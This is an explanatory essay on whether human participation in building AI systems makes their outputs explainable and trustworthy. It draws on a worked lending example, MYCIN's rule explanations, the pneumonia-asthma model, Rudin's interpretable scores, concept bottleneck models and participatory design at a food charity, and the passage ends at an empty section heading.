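# Whether human involvement in development makes AI outputs explainable and trustworthy

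## The reassurance and the terms it depends on

Companies and governments often cite human involvement as a reason to trust artificial intelligence (AI). People choose the data, train the system, check its answers and write the guidelines it should follow. Therefore, the argument goes, somebody can explain the system's outputs and the public can depend on them. This argument, called "the reassurance" here, combines several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

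*From data to decisioning* (2025), a Think Digital Partners article on AI in the UK public sector, gives a nearly complete version of the reassurance. It argues that humans belong "in the loop" at every stage, from development through testing to monitoring, and that their presence helps to make outcomes "trustworthy and explainable, which in turn builds public trust". Developers offer shorter versions. In *A human-in-the-loop approach to collaborating with gen AI*, written for Google, Jana (2026) says that people train the company's models, test them over time and fine-tune how they handle safety guidelines, and that this helps to keep the technology "consistently helpful and reliable". Jana does not promise explainability there, but Stryker, in *What is human-in-the-loop?*, written for IBM, says that human feedback before, during and after training makes models "more robust, interpretable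 and aligned with real-world needs".

IBM's *What is explainable AI?* (2023) defines explainable AI as a set of processes and methods that lets users "comprehend and trust" what machine learning algorithms produce. Later, in text that IBM last updated in February 2026, the page states that even the engineers who create such an algorithm cannot explain how it arrived at a specific result. IBM has therefore published both the reassurance and a denial of one claim it depends on, that developers can explain their systems' results.

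### Five steps

Spelled out in full, the reassurance goes like this:

1. Humans took part in developing the system.
2. So someone understands the system.
3. So someone can give correct reasons for a particular output.
4. So users can judge the outputs.
5. So people have good grounds to trust the system.

Hardly anyone disputes the opening line. The problem is with the four inferences introduced by "so". A small example from lending illustrates it.

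### A typed rule and a fitted model

Suppose a bank employee writes a program that approves a loan if the applicant's yearly income is at least three times the sum requested and the applicant has missed no payment in the past two years. When the program rejects someone, anyone who can read the rule can find the condition that caused the rejection. They can also ask the employee why she chose three and not four, since she had a reason for that choice before the applicant applied.

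Now suppose the bank uses a learned model, a system whose behaviour comes from numbers that a procedure adjusts automatically on data. The staff collect 50,000 past loans, each with a note of whether the borrower repaid. They settle on three facts about each applicant: income divided by the loan (x₁), missed payments in the past two years (x₂) and years at the current address (x₃). They also settle on a formula for combining them:

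z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the estimated chance that the applicant will repay. The numbers b, w₁, w₂ and w₃ have no values yet, and the fitting procedure sets them. It starts from arbitrary values, computes p for every past loan, compares each p with what happened (1 for repaid, 0 for not), and adjusts the four numbers slightly to reduce the total error. It repeats this until further changes no longer reduce the error.

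Suppose the procedure ends with b = −1.0, w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = −0.9 and w₃ = 0.1. An applicant earns three times the loan, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for five years. Then z = −1.0 + 2.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.0, which gives p ≈ 0.73. If the bank approves only applicants with p above 0.80, she gets no loan. Without the missed payment, z would be 1.9 and p about 0.87, so she would get it.

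The typed rule would also have turned her down for the missed payment. But nobody at the bank decided that a missed payment should count for −0.9. The staff chose the target, the inputs, the formula and the cut-off, and training on past loans set the weights. *Adoption of AI in the public sector*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, describes the human contribution as the "human-defined objectives" according to which machine learning systems improve at tasks. The weights also reflect the habits of earlier loan officers, which nobody intended, because the past loans record repayment only for people those officers approved.

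A person can still read a model with four numbers, but size and entanglement make models hard to read. In a neural network, the three facts would feed hundreds of sums like the one above, and the results would feed hundreds more. No single number would represent the effect of a missed payment on the result, because that effect would depend on everything else about the applicant. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, describes models with "millions of features connected in a complex web of dependent behaviours" and calls it extremely challenging to convey their internal state to people. According to The Journal's *This week's snazzy AI event in the RDS*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2026 that engineers can trace an ordinary error in older software through lines of code, whereas AI systems can produce decisions that their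 own creators cannot fully explain.

The contrast is less clear than Nadella suggests, because people also write programs that nobody follows in detail. The philosopher Boge notes that with very complex computer simulations, it may already be unclear how an output comes about in a given run, and he argues that AI adds a new dimension of opacity. Typing every line therefore doesn't guarantee understanding, though it does mean that someone once had some reason to include each line.

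### What people do in development

Stryker describes how people label examples, rate outputs, and answer queries about cases where the model's confidence is low. A fuller list of human involvement would include the decisions that surround this work.

| Stage | What people do | What they leave to the fitting procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Choose what the system should predict or produce, sometimes together with future users; decide which errors are worse | Nothing yet |
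| Gathering data | Choose sources, clean records, drop some of them | Which patterns in the data end up in the model |
| Labelling | Mark examples, such as emails as "spam" or "not spam" | Which traits of an email go with which label |
| Choosing the form | Pick the kind and size of model and the measure of error | The value of every adjustable number |
| Human feedback training | Write guidelines, rate or compare outputs | How ratings of some outputs carry over to all others |
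| Testing | Choose test cases, set the pass mark, try to provoke failures | Behaviour on the cases that nobody tried |
| Release and upkeep | Decide whether to release, watch error rates, order retraining | New values at each retraining |

All this human work can make a system much better or worse. But none of it involves writing down why a given input should lead to a given output, as the bank employee did when she typed her rule. Some of it is also less direct than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. In human feedback training, Stryker explains, raters' judgements train a separate "reward model", which then steers the system.

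### Where the chain can break

People can take part in developing an AI system without understanding it. Someone who has labelled ten thousand emails may never have seen the model. Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even specialists in computing have trouble working out why a system answers a particular input as it does.

It also matters who understands the system. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* uses Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, on which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". On this definition, the same model can be clear to its engineer and opaque to the loan officer. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, similarly distinguish between developers, who may or may not be able to follow the computation,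 experts in the field where the system is used, and lay users. An engineer's understanding does not help an applicant until somebody explains it in terms she can follow.

Suppose the engineer understands the system in the sense that she knows what data went in, how the layers connect and that the network misjudges about one loan in twelve. She could use this knowledge to predict next year's losses, but not to explain to an applicant why their estimate came out at 73 per cent.

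Even when someone can correctly explain an output, the explanation may not help the user judge it. With the four-number model, a loan officer can learn that the missed payment lowered the estimate from 87 to 73 per cent. That explanation of the calculation is nearly complete, but the officer still does not know whether this applicant would repay. Whether one missed payment deserves so much weight depends on 50,000 loans that the officer has never looked at.

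The last link, from being able to evaluate outputs to trusting them, fails for a different reason: users who are good at judging outputs will sometimes judge them to be bad. An officer may work out that the model regularly turns down reliable borrowers. Humans built the system, someone understands it, its outputs come with correct reasons, and he can evaluate them, but the sensible response is to stop trusting it.

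Trust does not always depend on the whole chain, either. Beisbart suggests that AlphaFold 2's record of predicting the shapes of proteins seems enough to justify belief in its next prediction. If that is right, somebody could use a track record to reach the final step without the three in the middle.

### What an explanation explains

The reassurance is appealing partly because "explain" can mean at least three things: describing how people made a system, saying why it gave a particular output, and showing that the output is justified.

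*What goes into an explanation?*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes two of these: process-based explanations, which demonstrate good governance throughout a system's design and use, and outcome-based explanations, which set out in plain language the reasoning behind a specific decision. *Best Practice AI*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes an example of the process-based kind, an "explainability statement" for a medical symptom checker that covers the tool's purpose, development, data and governance. A patient could read the whole statement and still not know why the checker sent her to a pharmacist rather than a hospital.

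Justifying a decision is different from explaining it or describing how the model was built. Suppose the missed payment in the lending example belonged to another customer with the same name. The bank could honestly describe how it built the model and correctly say that the missed payment tipped the decision, but the decision would still be wrong because the record was wrong.

Human participation helps most in explaining how a system came about, because the people who did the work can describe it. When a speaker then calls the system "explainable" without saying in which sense, a listener may well assume that this explanation also answers the other two questions.

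Explainability here means the degree to which someone can get correct and usable reasons for a system's output. There are two broad ways to provide it. An interpretable model is simple enough by design that its own calculation serves as the explanation, as with the four-number lending model. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method for a model already trained. One example is a feature attribution, which scores each input for its share in the output. The ICO's *Task 3* allows developers either to select a suitably explainable model or to add a supplementary tool, which should give a "close approximation" of the system's logic.

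The faithfulness of an approximate explanation is how accurately it describes what the model computed. Afroogh and colleagues argue that if a post-hoc explanation matched the model completely, the model would not have been a black box to begin with, so the explanation must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument works against claims to explain an opaque model completely. It is weaker against a claim about a single output, because someone could show that one missed payment tipped one decision without reproducing everything else the model does.

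Writers in the field use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. IBM treats interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and says that explainability also covers how the AI arrived at it. Afroogh and colleagues complain that others use the two terms interchangeably.

### Trust and what deserves it

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, while trustworthiness is the system's fitness to be depended on for a given use. People can depend on a bad system or refuse a good one. Fitness also varies with the use, so a model that is good enough to sort holiday photographs may be unfit to sort X-rays. In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, Tennison (2026), who chairs that panel for the UK government's digital service, groups "trustworthy AI" with the terms that are hard to define, and reports that the outputs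 of large language models are also hard to test.

IBM's phrase "comprehend and trust" makes the user's attitude part of the definition of the method. On a literal reading, a technique that led people to trust a poor system would meet half of that definition. IBM is not alone in emphasising trust. DARPA, the US defence research agency whose 2016 programme did much to establish explainable AI as a field, made users' trust its central objective, according to Afroogh and colleagues.

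*Building trust in AI means moving beyond black-box algorithms*, Zuccarelli's opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, similarly infers trustworthiness from interpretability. He writes that older models are less accurate but more interpretable, "and for this reason trustworthy". Being able to read a model helps people find its faults, but a readable model can still be untrustworthy. For example, a one-line rule that refuses every applicant from a certain postcode is easy to read, but no one should want a bank to use it.

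In practice, users need appropriate reliance, which means following the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation from a model that is right nine times in ten will do fairly well on average, but he will also pass on all its mistakes. To improve his work, he needs a way to tell which recommendations are wrong, rather than more trust in the model.

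### People in development and people in use

"Human involvement" can mean work on a system before release or review of its outputs afterwards. Stryker's definition of human-in-the-loop covers both, since it requires only that humans be involved "at some point in the AI workflow". Jana shifts from the first meaning to the second within a single post. She starts with the people who train and test models, then compares the approach to an aircraft's autopilot with a skilled pilot always at the controls. That comparison supports reviewing outputs while a system is in use, but it is irrelevant to what the autopilot's designers understood.

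Official promises of human involvement are mostly about the use of AI rather than its development. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs (DVA) states that it "does not use AI to make decisions without human involvement". In its *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* (2025), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources makes a similar promise about human oversight of decisions that affect people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Stryker quotes, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems during use.

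The developer works before the applicant's case exists, so cannot catch an error in it. A reviewer who sees the case may spot that the missed payment belongs to a namesake, even without knowing anything about weights or training. How much a reviewer sees varies. In its press release *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology promises to keep experts "in the loop throughout" when using Consult, a tool that sorts replies to public consultations. Officials will check the themes and the sorting on a dashboard, but on major consultations they will not review every reply individually. The ICO tells organisations that transparency requirements still apply when there is a human in the loop, and that they should consider how the system's recommendation informs the human decision.

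### Three positions

Disagreement about the reassurance is largely about which of its steps trust should depend on. One position, close to that of Think Digital Partners and Stryker, is that human participation throughout development ensures that AI is explainable and reliable. A second is that participation leaves a gap in understanding, which interpretable models and post-hoc explanations can fill. A third is that trust should depend on testing and on institutions that answer for the results. Afroogh and colleagues would have experts certify a system's performance "rather than attempting post-hoc explanations", and Bryson, in *AI & Global Governance: No One Should Trust AI*, wants engineers to build AI for accountability.

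## The case that human participation makes AI explainable and reliable

The case for human participation is stronger for designing a system than for labelling emails or rating answers, which give people little insight into a model. People can design a system so that its users stay in control of it, an approach for which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is a leading advocate. They can also design it so that it calculates with rules or quantities that somebody who knows the subject can read. This approach goes back at least to the 1970s, when programmers and doctors wrote medical rules by hand.

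### High automation with high control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a system can be high in both automation and human control, and rates them on separate scales. A phone camera, for example, sets the aperture and corrects for shaking hands, but the photographer sees the picture before taking it and can touch the screen to move the focus. Engineers had long treated automation and human control as opposite ends of one scale. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank ranked automation in ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human, and the car industry's levels of self-driving follow the same pattern.

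Shneiderman's most detailed example is a pump for pain relief after surgery. A plain morphine drip gives a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. A more automated pump could choose doses from the time of day and from body sensors, but sensors don't measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that the patient squeezes solves that problem but creates a risk of overdose, so designers add a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses. His preferred design keeps the trigger and the limits, uses machine learning to fit the dose to the patient, and shows patients why the limits matter. Staff at a hospital control centre watch hundreds of these pumps and review their records.

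Human control can make a system like the pump more reliable because the patient has information that the machine lacks. Shneiderman accepts leaving people out where their control wouldn't help. Airbags and pacemakers, for example, have to act too fast for anyone to intervene, so he wants them tested extensively instead. He also warns that too much automation or too much human control can kill people. Boeing's designers believed that the automatic flight control system on the 737 MAX could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Some trains limit human control with systems that stop drivers from taking curves too fast.

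Recent writers have largely adopted the framework. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates it with over-automation and over-control as the two ways to fail. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026) applies it to teachers, arguing that they should use generative AI fully but keep the consequential decisions. But there is no agreed way to measure either scale, and Shneiderman lists objective measures as future work. Without them, writers already disagree about how to classify familiar tools. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), which calls the framework revolutionary, classes a word processor with a spell-checker as low in control, while Shneiderman cites spell checking as a task that designers have carefully built to preserve control.

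The framework has a bigger gap as support for the reassurance that human involvement makes AI explainable and trustworthy, because controlling a machine often requires understanding only its buttons and displays. A lift passenger knows which floor she chose and where the lift is now, but she doesn't know why the scheduling algorithm sent her this lift and not the one next to it, and she doesn't need to. Shneiderman says that his framework lays a foundation for explainability but that guidelines for achieving it are beyond his paper. He derives trustworthiness from independent oversight by bodies such as regulators, auditors and insurers, not from the presence of human designers. His argument therefore supports the claim that human involvement can make AI reliable, but it doesn't establish that human involvement makes AI explainable.

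### MYCIN and the reasons its rules left out

The most direct way to make a system give human reasons is for humans to write those reasons into it. Researchers at Stanford University did this in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on serious infections. It was an expert system, meaning it applied if–then rules acquired from specialists. Under Rule 9, for example, if a bacterium is round and tests negative on the Gram stain, a standard staining test, MYCIN concludes that there is strong evidence, rated 0.8 by the rule's author, that the organism is *Neisseria*.

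MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looks up the rules for determining identity and checks their conditions. Each unknown condition becomes a new goal with rules of its own, and the program prompts the doctor for the facts it needs. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how MYCIN stores this chain of goals as a tree and produces explanations by moving up and down it.

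In a sample consultation, MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program prints the rule it is trying to apply: it already has the organism's stain, shape and oxygen needs, and if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence for a particular family of gut bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up a step in the reasoning, to the goal of identifying the organism. The command HOW moves down to the steps behind a conclusion. When the doctor uses it to check how the program established the organism's oxygen needs, the program refers her to rule 27. When she checks the stain, it shows that she entered the result herself in answer to question 11.

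These explanations show the rules that produced the advice, so they are faithful to a degree that is hard to achieve with post-hoc explanations. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the feature grew out of a debugging command that displayed the current rule in programming code. The team realised that an English version would give doctors "a partial justification" for the program's questions.

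William Clancey found out how incomplete MYCIN's explanations were when he tried to teach medical students from its rules, using a tutoring program named GUIDON. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The medical reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN contains nothing about bones or teeth, so it can print the rule but not the reason for it.

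People wrote every rule in MYCIN, but some of its behaviour had no medical reason and nobody had decided on it. The program tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which the team entered them. If it checks for alcoholism before steroids, the only reason may be that the alcoholism rule has a lower number. A student could easily mistake this for a diagnostic strategy.

Clancey's most awkward finding for the participation argument is that physicians his group asked to justify rules they believed and followed "very often can't explain why the rules are correct". Clancey thinks experts can skip the intermediate steps because those steps rarely change from case to case. Sometimes the reason they do remember is false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose, an account that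 later research discredited. A domain expert who helps develop a system can therefore contribute a good rule without being able to explain correctly why it works.

A defender could reply that the team should have asked the experts for more, and Clancey's own work gives this some support. He describes a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the rule on alcoholism, it explained that organisms from the mouth and throat can get into an alcoholic's lungs, and that the patient's defences are weak. So people can add missing reasons, but this takes a second round of work, and the original system gave good advice without it.

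Clancey later claimed less for such justifications. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he calls them after-the-fact design rationales, which help people to interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct. He also regretted labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and wrote that a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

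### The pneumonia model and the asthma pattern

MYCIN's authors had to know a pattern before they could write it down. Learned models can find patterns that nobody has written, and the question is whether experts can still read the result. With a generalised additive model, they often can. The model has this form:

output = constant + one curve per input + selected pairs

or, in symbols,

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

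For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, E[y] is its probability and g converts that probability to log-odds, the same scale as z in the lending example. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve fitted for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a two-dimensional map fitted for two inputs whose effects depend on each other. The lending model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. Because the model adds these terms together, a doctor can see from the age curve everything that age contributes, except through pair terms that include it.

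In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died, to predict who was at high risk and needed a hospital bed. The model used 46 facts about each patient and ten pairs of those facts. Its age curve ran from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about +0.35 for those over 85. If every other part contributed nothing, these values would lower a baseline risk of 10 per cent to 8 or raise it to nearly 14.

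Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here. The team measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. The additive model with pairs reached 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees and are hard for people to read.

One part of the model lowered the predicted risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. This pattern was real in the data, although doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. The model could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of that care. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost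 the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

Caruana's team expected the pattern because it had already appeared in a project in the 1990s. The most accurate model in that project was a neural network, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the kind of formula in the lending example. A less accurate method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's account of the episode, credits the modellers with noticing the odd rule and remarks that nobody needs medical training to question it. The modellers took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting, and the doctors worked out the probable cause.

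It took both a readable model to expose the pattern and people who knew how hospitals treat asthma to explain it. The usual version of the story, in which clinicians catch the machine's mistake, leaves out the model's role. The project's members knew how to fix the asthma problem, but they still dropped the neural network because they worried about similar problems they couldn't see. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia may also get aggressive treatment, so the network might have learned that pregnancy is protective.

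The 2015 model confirmed the worry about hidden patterns. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the earlier project had missed and that Caruana and colleagues suspect has the same cause. An odd curve for heart rate led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, because every rate that seemed normal had been entered as zero.

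### What experts can repair

Once people can see a bad pattern in an additive model, they can change it. Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) also describes adding a missing feature closely related to asthma and retraining the model. Removing the asthma term may leave some of the error in inputs that tend to go with asthma, such as wheezing. Redrawing it relies on an expert's number instead of one from the data, and that number is hard to check because the data contain few asthmatic patients who went without the extra care.

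Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the original version is a good model for health insurers, who want to know what happens to patients under the usual care. It is dangerous only when someone uses it to decide on that care. The fitting procedure doesn't take the intended use into account, so a person has to judge whether the model needs repair.

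Doctors have begun to make such repairs themselves. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool that lets doctors reshape a model's curves on screen. One physician on the team used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 patients. The temperature curve had a peak at 96°F with no physiological explanation, and a dip between 103 and 104°F that may have come from doctors waiting to see whether medicine would lower the fever. The physician flattened both, fearing that a child with a temperature in the dip's range might miss treatment, and commented that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer". The tool shows how each edit changes accuracy for different groups of patients and keeps a history of the edits, all of which users must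 confirm before saving.

This is about the strongest form participation takes, but it depends on the expert being right. For example, Caruana and colleagues thought in 2015 that the drop in predicted risk for pneumonia patients over 100 was probably an artefact of having so few patients that old, but they allowed that people who reach 100 might be unusually robust. *GAM Changer* (2021), which describes an earlier version of the editing tool, presents the drop as contrary to doctors' knowledge, and Caruana's 2022 slides list it as a problem to fix. The drop may well be an error, but a general policy of removing whatever surprises experts would also remove real discoveries.

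Expert input can also reduce accuracy somewhat. For the 1990s project, medical experts had divided continuous measurements into clinically meaningful ranges, including ten for age. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on those ranges, its AUC was about 0.01 lower than that of the version that fitted curves to the continuous measurements. This loss is small, but it would have removed most of the additive model's lead over logistic regression on this dataset.

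A model's size is a harder limit on this kind of checking. The same team built a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 facts about each patient and more than 4,000 terms. They showed the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients, and did not try to examine the whole model. A doctor can check a list like that against a patient's notes, but nobody is likely to check all 4,000 terms for another misleading pattern like the one for asthma.

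### Rudin's argument for simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin generalises from these cases, arguing that organisations should build interpretable models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. Her objection to post-hoc explanations resembles that of Afroogh and colleagues: an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, without anyone knowing which people.

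The main reply to Rudin is that simple models are less accurate. She calls this a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of arrests. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. An algorithm named CORELS produced the following model from data on Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
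- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on the same data. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

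COMPAS is also a useful test of the claim that human participation makes AI explainable, because experts designed it from surveys and their own knowledge instead of using machine learning. Human participation could hardly go further, but a defendant still cannot find out how the tool arrived at a score, because the formula is a trade secret. Rudin thinks the tool would be interpretable if its owner published it.

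Rudin also argues that readable models become more accurate as people work on them. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records of some cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The big gains came when the team read the results, noticed faults in the data and corrected them. She concludes that a law could ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require sellers to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

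### A score that fits on a card

Rudin's favourite kinds of model include the points-based score, which doctors have used for decades. In older scores the experts often chose the points themselves. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013) notes that a panel set the features and points of APACHE II, a score for very ill patients, from its members' prior beliefs. Newer methods leave the points to an algorithm, which looks for a model that makes the following total as small as possible:

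share of wrong predictions + λ × number of terms

The developer chooses λ. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a term only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. For a points score, the algorithm must also use whole numbers, which make the score much easier for a doctor to work out but the model much harder for a computer to find.

One score of this kind, 2HELPS2B, estimates the risk of seizures from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity in the brain. *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring* gives the points. Brief rhythmic bursts known as BIRDs count for 2. A history of seizures and each of four other EEG findings count for 1. The total gives the risk:

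| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

A patient whose EEG shows BIRDs and who has had seizures before scores 2 + 1 = 3, so her risk is 50 per cent. If the EEG also showed a repeating pattern faster than twice a second, she would score 4, and her risk would be 73 per cent. With BIRDs alone, she would score 2, and her risk would be 27 per cent. The risks in the table match the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−(points − 3)), so this is the same kind of model as the lending one, with weights that a nurse can add up without a computer.

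Experts contributed a great deal to this score. Researchers used 5,427 EEG recordings to build it, and its inputs are patterns that neurologists had already learned to recognise and name. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), which reports similar work with Massachusetts General Hospital, notes that neurologists need extensive training to read these patterns. The score therefore depends on skilled human judgement, and if the neurologist misreads the EEG, the mistake will carry through to the score. The score also shares a limitation with MYCIN, because it contains no explanation of why BIRDs lead to seizures.

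But any hospital can test the score on its own patients without needing a company to open its software. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied it to 670 routine EEGs from intensive care. Doctors had ordered more than three-quarters of these because of seizures or unexplained changes in consciousness.

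Rudin's case is strongest for decisions like these, where a few meaningful facts carry most of the information. She admits that interpretable models take more computation and expertise, and that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where neural networks have brought major gains. When she wrote, she had never met a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model. Her experience covered health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, but it is weak evidence about problems where the input is a photograph or a page of text.

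### Human concepts inside neural networks

Researchers have tried to bring some of the same benefits to images. One approach forces a neural network to pass through concepts that people have chosen. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to grade arthritis from X-rays of the knee. An ordinary network goes straight from the image to the grade. Theirs first estimates features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint, and then works out the grade from those estimates alone. One version of the training makes this total as small as possible:

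error in the grade + λ × error in the concepts

The method requires more human work because people have to label the concepts in the training images, but it lets a radiologist who sees that the network has wrongly reported a bone spur correct that entry, and the grade changes accordingly. The network was about as accurate as an ordinary one on the knee X-rays and slightly less accurate at identifying birds. Correcting the concepts improved its predictions, though in these tests the researchers took the corrections from existing labels rather than having doctors make them live.

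However, a concept score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose the network outputs 0.91 for "bone spur" when it has detected other signs of severe disease, and 0.87 when it hasn't. A radiologist would read both numbers as "yes", but the second half of the network can use the difference, so the explanation looks complete when it isn't. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that information can leak in this way even when the named concepts have nothing to do with the task.

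In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) proposed measures of leakage and found that these predicted how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts. They also found substantial leakage in a popular variant that represents each concept with many numbers, in every setting they tested. Developers can reduce leakage by rounding each concept's score to yes or no, but the network then loses any useful information that the experts left off their list.

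A second approach lets people tell a network what to ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had annotators mark irrelevant parts of the input and added a penalty to the training:

prediction error + λ × Σ (mark × sensitivity)²

The mark is 1 for an input that a person has called irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The sensitivity is how much the prediction would shift after a tiny change to that input. Training penalises sensitivity to marked inputs, which pushes the network towards predictions that do not depend on them. In one test, the researchers put a grey patch in a corner of pictures of handwritten digits. The patch's shade indicated the digit during training but was random during testing. An ordinary network relied on the patch and did badly in the test, while adding the penalty restored most of its accuracy.

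*Making Deep Neural Networks Right for the Right Scientific Reasons by Interacting with Their Explanations* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a real problem, detecting disease in sugar beet leaves. The network performed well, but explanations of its predictions showed that it was using areas outside the leaf. Plant scientists saw the problem and marked those areas as irrelevant, and retraining with the penalty moved the network's attention to the leaf tissue. As in the asthma case, experts could correct the fault only after it became visible. Here a post-hoc explanation revealed it, so the repair depended on the quality of the explanation method. The penalty also covers only the shortcuts people have noticed.

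### When the people affected help to design the system

Advocates of participatory design want the people who live with a system's decisions to help design it, alongside experts such as doctors and plant scientists. In *WeBuildAI*, one of the fullest attempts at this, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation. Sending food to the nearest one saves volunteers time, but sending it to the poorest area may do more good.

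Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff all helped decide which factors should count, such as travel time and local poverty. Each participant then compared pairs of possible recipients, and an algorithm used the answers to build a model of that person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and they chose whichever of the two represented them better. For each donation, the individual models ranked the possible recipients and a voting method combined the rankings. The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count.

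In tests on the charity's past donations, the resulting algorithm distributed food more fairly than human dispatchers had, without making journeys longer. Participants better understood how such an algorithm makes decisions, and the process revealed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff chose where to send food. Participants also felt that the procedure was fairer, which is separate from understanding it.

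This is good evidence that lay people can shape an algorithm and learn from doing so. The approach worked partly because the design was simple. Each person's priorities became a short list of weights, and the votes combined those priorities in a way the charity could describe. But the evidence comes from one small charity and from people who had spent several sessions on the project. An organisation that joined the scheme a year later would have needed someone to explain the algorithm from scratch.

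Critics doubt that most participation looks like this. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns of "participation-washing", in which a company consults people to make a project look legitimate, or counts labelling work as participation even though the labellers have no say. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed practitioners, and found that most projects consulted people without giving them real power over the design.

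Defenders can fairly answer that this is an objection to sham participation, and that WeBuildAI shows what genuine participation looks like. But if the benefits depend on participants being able to change the factors and the weights, the mere fact that people took part shows very little. A developer who wants credit for participation should be able to name a decision that participants changed.

### The participation that produces explanations

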